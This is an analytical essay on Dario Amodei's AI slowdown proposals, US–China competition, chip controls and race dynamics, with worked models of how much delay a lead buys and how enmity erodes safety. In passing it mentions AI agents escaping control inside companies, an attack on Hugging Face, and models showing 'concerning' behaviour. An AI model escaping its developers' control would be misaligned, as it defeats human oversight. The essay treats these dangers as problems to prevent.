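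Anthropic took some steps of its own. It planned to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to align the model better and improve the protection of its weights. Dozens of technical staff had moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Puel had called the unilateral measures in the September essay modest, but noted that no AI company had made such commitments before. The November delay was a larger sacrifice because it held back Anthropic's next product.

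None of this requires anything from China, but it could help with the third step. A waiting period is much more definite than a limit on the rate of self-improvement, so both governments would at least know what they were agreeing to. The United States would also be better placed to ask China for a limit if it had already imposed one on its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends something like this sequence, beginning with American regulation and then trying to extend it abroad. The group adds that a domestic slowdown would also slow China down.

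The sequence could also stall at its first step, the domestic slowdown. Trump has argued for lighter rules at home because China might catch up. Amodei answers that stricter export controls would preserve the American lead and so give American companies room to be careful. That may persuade some American officials, but it makes the domestic slowdown depend on restrictions that China objects to.

### How specific are the proposals?

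Amodei specifies who should impose the restrictions he wants and what they should do. He wants Congress to pass three named bills and the government to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had already asked, in the September essay, for action against remote access to data centres outside China. Some of these measures would be hard to enforce, but American officials could start most of them without asking Beijing.

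Amodei lists possible agreements and says governments should try to reach them. The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs about chips in the September essay and one sentence about sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing. The imbalance is smaller if one includes the four levels, which set out what the two countries might agree on. Amodei says less about how they would get from one level to the next, or what either should do if the other broke an agreement.

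Some of this vagueness is reasonable. The United States can restrict its own exports, but an agreement also needs China's consent, and nobody knows in advance what China will demand. Anthropic also has no authority to negotiate for the United States, and Shultz thinks that a technology executive should not be making diplomatic recommendations. Nine days before the September summit, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders seemed uninterested in a joint slowdown and perhaps hostile to it.

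But an organisation outside government can be more precise than Amodei has been about which forum to use and what work to do first. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means of verification together. These recommendations do not require the US or China to slow down yet, and Anthropic could support them without changing its position on chips.

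The largest gap is in what Amodei offers China. Because he wants to keep export controls, his offer excludes the chips that Chinese companies have said they badly need. It still includes protection from shared dangers, better information about accidents, and American restraint in return for Chinese restraint. These could be worth a good deal to a government that was seriously worried about losing control of AI, but would be worth less to one that thought the danger exaggerated or suspected the United States of wanting a treaty to protect its lead.

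A speed limit could add to that suspicion, because the United States would stay ahead if both countries slowed to the same pace. The New Indian Express says certification rules would similarly lock competitors into the order they held when the rules were adopted. China might accept second place under a treaty if it expected to fall further behind without one, but it would have little reason to sign if it expected to catch up. Amodei could make the offer more attractive by promising to relax some chip controls once China had complied for a set period, but that would conflict with his wish to keep the lead as large as possible.

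Falcucci suggests a smaller change, in which Amodei would put less emphasis on the contest between democracy and autocracy and more on what every country stands to lose, as Falcucci thinks the Cold War talks did. This might make it easier for Chinese officials to respond, although they would not receive anything more.

Anthropic's actions favour competition even more than its proposals do. It has cut off Chinese-controlled customers, publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling its models and testified to the Senate in favour of chip controls. The Council on Foreign Relations relays reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran". The clearest case of Anthropic staff working directly with Chinese counterparts, the Geneva talks, was in 2023. A company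 cannot sign a treaty, but it can send people to unofficial talks and share safety methods and incident reports with Chinese labs. Anthropic could do much more of this while still opposing all advanced chip sales to China.

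## Can a lead over China pay for a slower and safer pace?

Amodei wants both to hold China back and to slow AI down. He connects the two by arguing that a lead would let American companies slow down and work on safety without falling behind. In 2024 he wanted a lead in order to win, and he didn't propose using it to go more carefully until 2026.

### What the lead is for

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure an advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips from its rivals, and then offer other countries the benefits of AI on certain conditions. The coalition would use military superiority to deter its rivals and the benefits to attract other countries, until the rivals also preferred accepting the conditions to competing. The strategy called for speed and did not include a slowdown for safety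 work.

Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls this a "shockingly simplistic view of international relations" that sorts countries into good democracies and bad autocracies. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says that some people privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He considers it fundamentally flawed even if American national security is all that matters. By Amodei's own later standards, the strategy's main weakness is that the coalition would hurry to build systems it might not be able to control.

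In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* turned the idea into a more detailed plan. Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by agreeing on common standards for approving new drugs. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less natural partners willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes that "the entire world would eventually join", but he thinks even a smaller coalition would be well placed to contain and outcompete the countries outside it.

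China could therefore join in principle. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants for Americans, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The Chinese Communist Party would have to accept limits on how it governs China, a much bigger concession than limiting dangerous AI experiments.

The September essay's terms were easier for China to accept, because China could sign an agreement on biological weapons, for instance, without changing its political system. The essay also gave the lead a new use, since democracies could slow down by as much as they were ahead. Chip restrictions would therefore give democracies more time for safety work as well as keep China weaker.

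For this exchange to work, four things have to be true:

1. The United States has a lead.
2. Restrictions on China preserve the lead or lengthen it.
3. The time gained goes to safety.
4. China can be brought into an agreement later, before the lead runs out.

### How much time a lead buys

Under the rule, the United States can gain a delay equal to its lead over China. Suppose it leads by L months, measured in months of progress at the normal pace, then slows to a fraction r of that pace while China carries on as before. The gap shrinks by 1 − r months every month, so China catches up after L/(1 − r) months. In that time American companies make only r × L/(1 − r) months' worth of progress. The difference between those two numbers is the delay gained, exactly L months.

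If the United States has a 6-month lead and slows to half speed, China catches up after 12 months, and the United States has gained 6 months of extra time. China would catch up after 6 months if American companies stopped completely, and after 24 months if they continued at three-quarters speed, but the gain would still be 6 months in either case. A gentler slowdown therefore delays the day China catches up without gaining more time in total.

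Amodei wants an "extra year or two" for safety work. If China doesn't slow down, that requires the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May. Epoch measures a lead of about seven months, which would allow only about seven extra months.

If China keeps up its pace, every month the United States delays shortens its lead by a month. Amodei was therefore wrong, in that case, to write in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The United States would probably also end the slowdown well before China caught up, since Amodei regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger and nobody can measure the gap exactly. If American officials insisted on keeping a 3-month lead, a lead of 7 months would allow only 4 months of delay.

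Amodei could still be right if Chinese labs also slowed down because they had less to learn from. Suppose Chinese progress falls to a fraction q of its normal pace, where q is larger than r. China then catches up after L/(q − r) months, and the delay gained is L(1 − r)/(q − r). With a lead of 6 months, American progress at half speed and Chinese progress at 80 per cent, China takes 20 months to catch up and the United States gains 10 months of delay.

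In this example, American progress falls by 50 percentage points and Chinese progress by 20, so 40 per cent of the slowdown carries over to China. The formula reduces to L/(1 − f), where f is the share that carries over. The table gives the delay gained, in months.

| Lead at the start | China keeps its pace | A quarter of the slowdown passes on | Half of the slowdown passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
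| 7 months | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 12 months | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 24 months | 24 | 32 | 48 |

A seven-month lead would allow a one-year American slowdown only if about 40 per cent of that slowdown passed on to China. A two-year slowdown would require about 70 per cent to pass on.

The same reasoning answers an objection from The New Indian Express, which finds an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both can happen if China slows down even more than the United States does, but that is a demanding condition. The lead in early 2026 was no longer than a year earlier, so Chinese labs had roughly matched the American pace despite the chip controls. If American companies went at half speed, the controls and the loss of American models to learn from would together have to cut Chinese progress by more than half for the lead to grow.

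All of this assumes that each country moves at a steady pace, which recursive self-improvement could change. A Chinese lab whose AI began improving itself quickly might close the remaining gap in weeks. This is another reason for the United States to keep part of its lead in reserve.

### How large the lead is

Recent estimates of the US lead agree fairly well. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind, close to Epoch's figure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The top of his range only matches the bottom of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May.

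These estimates compare only the abilities of models, but a country's strength in AI depends on more than that. Anthropic lists four fronts of competition: how capable the models are, how widely companies and governments at home use them, how far they spread abroad, and whether the country stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. It concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster. So if the United States slowed down by the full length of its lead in models, it could already be behind in military use.

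The estimates also don't measure how fast Chinese labs would move without American models to learn from, because the labs are still learning from those models. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. Zvi also believes the lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. Leading requires different work from catching up, since a lab that has caught up can no longer learn from others' results which methods succeed.

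How much the United States would lose by giving up its lead depends on how much a few months matter. In June Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A seven-month lead is about a fifth as long, and its military value may be modest while both countries still need years to build drones and train soldiers. In that case, giving it up for safety would be reasonable. But if AI soon speeds up its own development, seven months could matter far more, and American officials would be much less willing to let the gap close.

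### What chip restrictions add to the lead

Anthropic has a good case that the United States is pulling ahead in compute. Its May paper cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if restrictions were tightened. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound.

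Yet the lead in models is only several months. This may be partly because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability multiplies the compute required. If every step took ten times as much compute as the last, an 11-fold advantage would provide a lead of only slightly more than one step. Smuggling, remote access and distillation can make up some of the difference.

The same relationship works in favour of safety. On that assumption, an American lab that gave up half its compute would lose only about three-tenths of a step. This would not shorten the lead much, but it would not slow AI down much either, since with China's pace unchanged, any delay shortens the lead by the same amount. It would be better to give the compute to safety researchers. They would get half the lab's machines, while its progress would fall by much less than half. Amodei presents the lead as a way to gain time,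 but the American advantage in compute may improve safety with less loss of the lead when companies use it directly for safety research.

Ordinary safety rules would slow development even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. If that meant America progressed at 98 per cent of its normal speed, a seven-month lead would last about 29 years even if China never slowed. Companies can run tests and audits without a large lead, so the length of the lead matters mainly for an actual limit on the speed of development.

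### Whether the United States could slow down alone

The United States might not need China's agreement if an American slowdown also slowed China enough. In *America First*, mtslive points out an apparent tension between American AI leaders' warnings that China will overtake the United States if America slows down and their claims that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to copying American models. If the claims about copying are right, slowing American models might be enough to slow AI everywhere, with "no treaty required".

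Amodei's own statements show this tension. He says that distillation cannot take China past the United States, but also that China would pull ahead if democracies slowed too much. Both can be true if Chinese labs can also advance by themselves, which they probably can. They have talented researchers, and mtslive notes that American labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered. But the more of China's success Amodei attributes to distillation, the less reason he has to fear that China would pull ahead without new American models to distill.

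Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The argument in mtslive draws mostly on social media posts, including one researcher's rough estimate, and its author calls it speculation. He would like to know how much of each new model from outside the United States derives from the public capabilities of American models. That proportion is close to the share f in the formula above, and a good estimate of it would do more to settle the argument than another measurement of the gap.

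ChinaTalk separates two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what companies use to make progress, such as compute or AI that does AI research. According to ChinaTalk, the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. In the other, companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. If following American models saves Chinese labs six months, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of material to learn from. The true gap might stay the same or even grow.

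Holding models back is therefore the easier policy to combine with staying ahead. But like tests before release, it does little about agents that escape control inside a company. To reduce that risk, companies have to develop models more slowly, which uses up the lead.

The case for acting alone also depends on secrecy. Chinese labs can learn from published research, spies and conversations in San Francisco, and a company that slows down to work on safety will probably publish some of what it finds. Better security would help preserve the lead during a slowdown, so Anthropic's demand for protection against theft is relevant to safety as well as competition.

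### Whether Americans would spend the lead on safety

A lead makes a slowdown possible, but it may also make the leader less willing to slow. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent ten miles away, has good reason to run. Two runners who start side by side would do better to call the race off, because each has a serious chance of dying. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States should race less when China is close behind, and disagree with Amodei's view that DeepSeek's success was a reason for tighter chip controls.

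They also consider races with momentum, in which each extra bit of lead is worth more than the last. In their example, a country whose AI is 5 per cent better than its rival's might be 5 per cent more likely to win a war, while one whose AI is 10 per cent better might be 20 per cent more likely to win. The leading country then gains the most by pressing on. A race would have this momentum if AI sped up its own development, which Amodei believes it has begun to do. If he is right, a government that cares only about power will be least willing to slow down when its lead is longest, which is when his rule would let it slow down most.

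Anthropic argues the opposite, that a large lead relieves the pressure to cut corners. Both effects could exist together, since a larger lead reduces the fear of losing and increases the reward for continuing. The footrace comparison also leaves out the danger that the winner loses control of the AI it has built. An American government that took this danger seriously would have a reason to slow down that the leading runner does not.

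Kumari reports that Trump has so far treated the lead as something to preserve rather than use to slow down. Anthropic has sometimes encouraged this view. Its May paper called 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity for American AI", which suggests using a lead to get further ahead. By September, Amodei wanted the lead for a different purpose, but officials whom Anthropic persuades to seek a lead can use it as they like.

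American companies also compete with one another. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slowed by the full lead over China would fall behind its American rivals long before any Chinese lab caught up. While Anthropic was delaying its next model, Google was releasing four Gemini 4 models in about a month. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's six-week delay, about a fifth of the lead over China, gave it more time to work on its own model but did not slow the American frontier if Google kept going.

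This is why Amodei wants the law to bind every American company. Longer chip restrictions would not solve the problem, because a two-year lead over China would leave Anthropic and Google competing as closely as before. Investors may be less of an obstacle than people assume. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters, that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay and its new waiting period.

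If companies did slow down, Amodei thinks they should use the time for better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model), according to The Indian Express. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period exempts safety work, so safety researchers can use the new model before it can help build its successor.

The slowdown may be too short, because the rule sets its length by how far behind China is, which is unrelated to how long the safety problems take to solve. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's November proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a ban on AI that is too powerful for humans to control. If safety takes a decade, even a two-year lead would not be enough, and only an agreement with China or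 greatly slowing Chinese progress could provide the time.

### Bringing China in before the lead runs out

Under the September rule, American companies have to speed up again once their lead is gone, unless they have made their models safe by then or China has agreed to slow down too. Negotiators therefore have to reach an agreement with China before the lead runs out. With a lead of seven months, a complete halt would give them seven months before China caught up. If the companies kept working at half speed, negotiators would have 14 months, and at three-quarters speed, 28.

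This favours mild measures that start early, such as the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants. If a company normally produces a new generation of models every six months and the wait adds two or three months to each, its progress would fall to between two-thirds and three-quarters of normal speed. A seven-month lead would then last 21 to 28 months. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the lead would last longer and the safety gains would come more slowly. A slowdown this gradual suits treaty negotiations, but it does less about the swarm of agents that Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months, because a year at three-quarters speed delays dangerous capabilities by only three months.

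Goldstein and Salib's argument suggests agreement might become easier as the lead shrinks. In their footrace, the runner who is miles behind would gladly call off the race, but the one near the finish would not. When they are level, both have reason to stop. If the same is true of governments, American officials might take a treaty more seriously as China caught up, and using up the lead on safety would also help bring about an agreement. Anthropic expects engagement to go best while the lead is large. That may be true of China's willingness to talk, but it overlooks the possibility that a large lead could make the United States less willing to agree.

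Parity is also the worst time to discover that no agreement is possible. Goldstein and Salib accept that runners who are level should "run like mad" if they can't call off the race. If the United States used up its lead without a treaty it could verify, both it and China would be in that position. Negotiators would need to have the terms and the means of verifying them ready while American companies were still ahead. Amodei's rule gives them no more time to do this than it gives the safety researchers.

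## Does treating China as the adversary make the race more dangerous?

In his rule for slowing down, Amodei treats the rivalry with China as a fact that American companies must adjust to. His critics answer that Americans help create the rivalry by describing China as an enemy, and that Anthropic's warnings may cause the reckless race Amodei wants to prevent. They argue that hostile descriptions make both countries more afraid of losing, that this fear leads both to go faster, and that companies in a hurry neglect safety.

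This worry predates Anthropic. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the point that talk of a race carries its own risks, whether or not anyone is racing. People who believe they are in a race come to see precautions as obstacles, and they compete on research they could have done together.

### From fear to speed

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building AI that people cannot control, directs the argument at Amodei's entente strategy. *The Hopium Wars*, his essay, calls the strategy a delusion and argues that if the West pursues it, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to win. Tegmark calls the result a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

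This argument depends on Tegmark's premise that companies are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to controlling it. AGI means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Someone who expects to test such a system safely in a sealed laboratory could accept Tegmark's account of how each country would behave and still want to win. The attack on Hugging Face makes that expectation harder to defend than it was when Tegmark wrote in 2024. He also argued that year, in remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, that AGI is "so uncontrollable that China won't want it either". That would give the two countries a common interest, but only if Chinese leaders share his view of the danger.

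Nathan Robinson of Current Affairs blames nationalism. He thinks Amodei sees China as an existential threat rather than a country of people with the same basic desires and fears as Americans. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, and Robinson replies that being authoritarian at home does not make a country a danger to others. He says Americans should instead ask whether China is aggressive. He also thinks Amodei ignores the security dilemma and makes it worse by emphasising hostility.

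Robinson is right that repression at home and conquest abroad are different dangers that need different evidence. But how a government treats other countries depends partly on what it can do without serious consequences, so China's conduct while it trails in AI is weak evidence of what it would do with an overwhelming advantage. It is also uncertain how the United States would use such an advantage, which is one reason Chinese leaders might fear an American lead.

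There is good evidence that Americans use fear of China to argue for speed. Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same pattern in diplomacy, where everyone professes support for responsible AI but rivalry leads governments to postpone or weaken actual constraints.

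Companies that dislike regulation would probably have fought it even if they couldn't cite China, so these examples do not show how many safety rules the United States would have without that argument. Anthropic differs from these lobbyists because it cites China to justify chip controls while asking for stricter laws at home. But opponents of regulation can still quote a company known for caution calling a Chinese lead a grave danger, and leave out its request for regulation.

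There is much less evidence that American rhetoric speeds up China. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". This is one person's complaint about a government document, but it suggests how American rhetoric could weaken the people in China whom Anthropic most needs.

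### Is China racing?

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer version of this argument, in which the race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and many people who describe it as a race with China stand to gain from doing so.

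Transformer's article, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives the evidence. AI+, China's most comprehensive national plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. On AGI, the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A state-led AGI project would require central control of the country's compute, but the government has made no concerted effort to establish it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are useful to everyone and give nobody permanent dominance.

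Other evidence suggests that China may be racing. The chief executives of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, although they spend far less on it than American companies do. *The three main doctrines* points to a 1-trillion-yuan investment plan by the Bank of China and to a report that Beijing told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Even a government that mainly wants AI for factories will want better general models. And Chinese labs are only about seven months behind, so one of them could build something dangerous even if Beijing never set out to win a race. The evidence that China isn't racing is therefore better evidence of its government's aims than of the risk from its companies.

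*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that the Chinese government is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this idea a "dangerous fiction" because acting on it could make it true. This is plausible but hard to test, because hostile rhetoric usually coincides with chip controls and stronger American models, and either of those could push China to speed up even without the rhetoric.

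### What would the winner control?

Bauschard objects that Amodei fears uncontrollable AI yet expects it to obey the Chinese state, and says he imagines "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution". The two fears are compatible, but the objection still matters to the case for racing, because the more likely AI is to escape its builder's control, the less difference it makes who builds it first.

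Amodei can reply that American companies are more likely to keep control. He wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz calls this patently untrue, noting that OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of "concerning" behaviour by its models. He also says Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Amodei weakens his own claim when he writes in his essay that every frontier company should treat the attack on Hugging Face as its own failure. Describing China as the careless competitor can make American companies look safer than they are.

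Bauschard does not want the United States to stop competing. He agrees that it needs cyber defences and drones that can match China's, but he wants Amodei to say which advantage he fears. If China could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that the United States could not detect or repair, that would be a serious danger regardless of benchmark rankings. A narrow threat like this could justify better defences without justifying a general race. Amodei would probably answer that a sufficiently capable general model would help with cyberattacks, drones and much else at once, so a country cannot defend itself against each use separately for long.

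The danger of losing might also be smaller than racers believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive advantage, and that racing would increase other risks, including nuclear instability. It adds that fear of a rival's dominance is as good a reason for a mutual limit as for a race. That is true if each side can trust the limit to hold, but a government without that trust will still be tempted to race.

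### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the link between hostility and carelessness mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

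A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can do one of two things:

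- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ.

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result.

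Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.4. If the leader took every precaution, the follower would get 0.6 by staying behind and about 0.8 by overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader would cut its safety to get back in front, and the follower would cut again. They stop when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster one half. At that point, the follower gets 0.3 whether it stays behind or overtakes.

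If the lead grows to 0.3 and enmity stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.75. If enmity grows to 0.6 at the same time, safety stays at 0.5 despite the longer lead. The table shows the leader's safety for other values of lead and enmity.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
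| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Unless the race is already completely safe, a longer lead makes it safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Anthropic's policy might raise both. Chip controls lengthen the lead, but they and the language Anthropic uses to argue for them may also make China more hostile. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the lead or the enmity between the United States and China, and the numbers above are invented.

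Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's affects the calculation above, because the leader can always retake first place with more safety than the follower used. While the United States leads, then, the danger depends on how much China dreads an American victory. Frightening Americans about China would make the race more dangerous in the model only if it also changed what Chinese leaders expected a victorious America to do.

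By that standard, the terms Amodei offers matter more than the language he uses. The coalition he proposes would require its members to reject AI-powered repression, and the CCP might see an American victory on those terms as the end of its rule. His assurance that he doesn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine should reduce enmity, if Chinese leaders believe it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest other ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

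The model also supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about American companies. When more than two teams compete, Δ is the gap between the top two, and at present both of those are American. If enmity can differ between rivals, the lowest Δ/e among them limits the leader's safety. An American rival 0.05 behind with an enmity of only 0.1 would limit safety to 0.5, the same limit as a Chinese rival 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.4. Even if the United States then doubled its lead over China or ended the enmity between them entirely, the American rival would still limit the leading company's safety to 0.5.

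The model leaves out governments, treaties and inspectors. It assumes that precautions always slow development, whereas some safety work makes products more useful. It also assumes that everyone agrees on how dangerous the AI is, although real disputes about racing are often about that. The paper acknowledges that it also leaves out uncertain capabilities and a race that unfolds over time.

The model's biggest simplification is that the race has a finish line. The Trump administration titled its action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises it for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Lawfare's article argues that military AI has no endpoint, only an accumulation of dangerous capabilities, and that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. If so, being second at any given moment is less disastrous than in the model,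 and countries have less reason to take risks with safety. But the real contest could be closer to the model if the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement could no longer be caught.

### What hostile language does to voters

In his letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He doesn't name the study, but his description fits an experiment that Ghosn and Bayram (2025) report in *The cost of dehumanization*. In October and November 2018, they recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov and analysed answers from 908 of them.

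All participants read that military and intelligence chiefs thought the United States needed to cooperate with Iran to defeat ISIS in Syria, and then about a fictional senator who had opposed cooperation but changed his mind after a briefing. The researchers randomly varied the senator's party and his earlier words. In one version, he had said that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the other, he had called Iran's government a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared any agreement with it to one with the devil.

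Participants rated their support for cooperation from 1 to 4. When the senator was a Republican, the average was 2.85 after the plain refusal and 2.45 after the dehumanising words. The estimated share who strongly supported cooperation fell from 20 to 9 per cent, and the share who strongly opposed it rose from 7 to 16 per cent. The effect was smaller when the senator was a Democrat, with strong support falling by about 4 percentage points. Ghosn and Bayram conclude that such language makes it harder for politicians to cooperate with an enemy when they later need its help.

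The experiment is well designed, but it tells us little about Amodei. He calls the Chinese government authoritarian and a grave danger, which is harsh criticism but does not describe its members as less than human. His language is closer to the plain refusal, and the experiment could not measure the harm done by such a refusal because it had no group in which the senator had never opposed cooperation. It also concerned Iran and a senator rather than China and a company director. Falcucci acknowledges that the study measured the effect on the public, not on the leaders who make decisions. That public was American, so the study offers no evidence about whether hostile words make Chinese leaders less willing to sign an agreement.

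The finding is more useful as a warning that if politicians turn Anthropic's measured claim about the CCP into talk of an evil enemy, they may later struggle to win support for the agreements Amodei wants.

### How much is Anthropic's doing?

Anthropic's defenders can argue that the rivalry would exist even if Amodei had never mentioned China. Transformer dates American fear of losing the AI race to 2017, when China announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch. Anthropic was not founded until 2021, and the Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022, more than two years before Amodei's essay on DeepSeek.

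However, Transformer calls Amodei a key player in spreading the case for denying China chips. It also cites a WIRED report that Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, was among the people behind the Biden controls. Anthropic joined an existing campaign and strengthened it, so it bears some responsibility for the effects but could not have prevented them by keeping quiet.

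Friendlier language about China would reduce only part of the pressure to race, because commercial pressure would also remain. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes simulation games in which sometimes only companies raced each other, especially when governments let them act freely and ignored the risks. In most games, though, governments raced each other through their companies. Players' choices are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but they suggest that national rivalry and commercial competition reinforce each other.

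China also has its own reasons to compete. It wants economic growth, which AI could help it achieve despite a shrinking workforce. Chinese companies need customers, and the DeepSeek researcher who complained of a "cruel arms race" was worried about other companies' models. These motives weaken the idea that American rhetoric created the competition. But they are mostly economic, and a country seeking growth has less need to be first, whatever the risks, than one that fears subjugation. American rhetoric could still make the competition more dangerous by feeding that fear.

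Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the people running the race are as powerless as they say. In April she observed that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all warned of enormous danger while apparently submitting to the arms race, and asked why they couldn't simply agree to pause. She also asked why they couldn't reach an agreement with China's leader, and whether he would refuse to talk or they had nothing he wanted. By September, Alberto reports, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had expressed support for Amodei's proposal. That was easier than slowing down, but it shows that competitors can publicly endorse restraint while they are still rivals.

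### Can a hawk sell an agreement?

Amodei's hard line on China might even help him promote cooperation. Voters may infer that a deal with an adversary serves the national interest if a hawk proposes it, because hawks are reluctant to make such deals. Opponents can call the same deal naive if it comes from a politician with a soft reputation. Ronald Reagan, for example, called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed a missile treaty with it.

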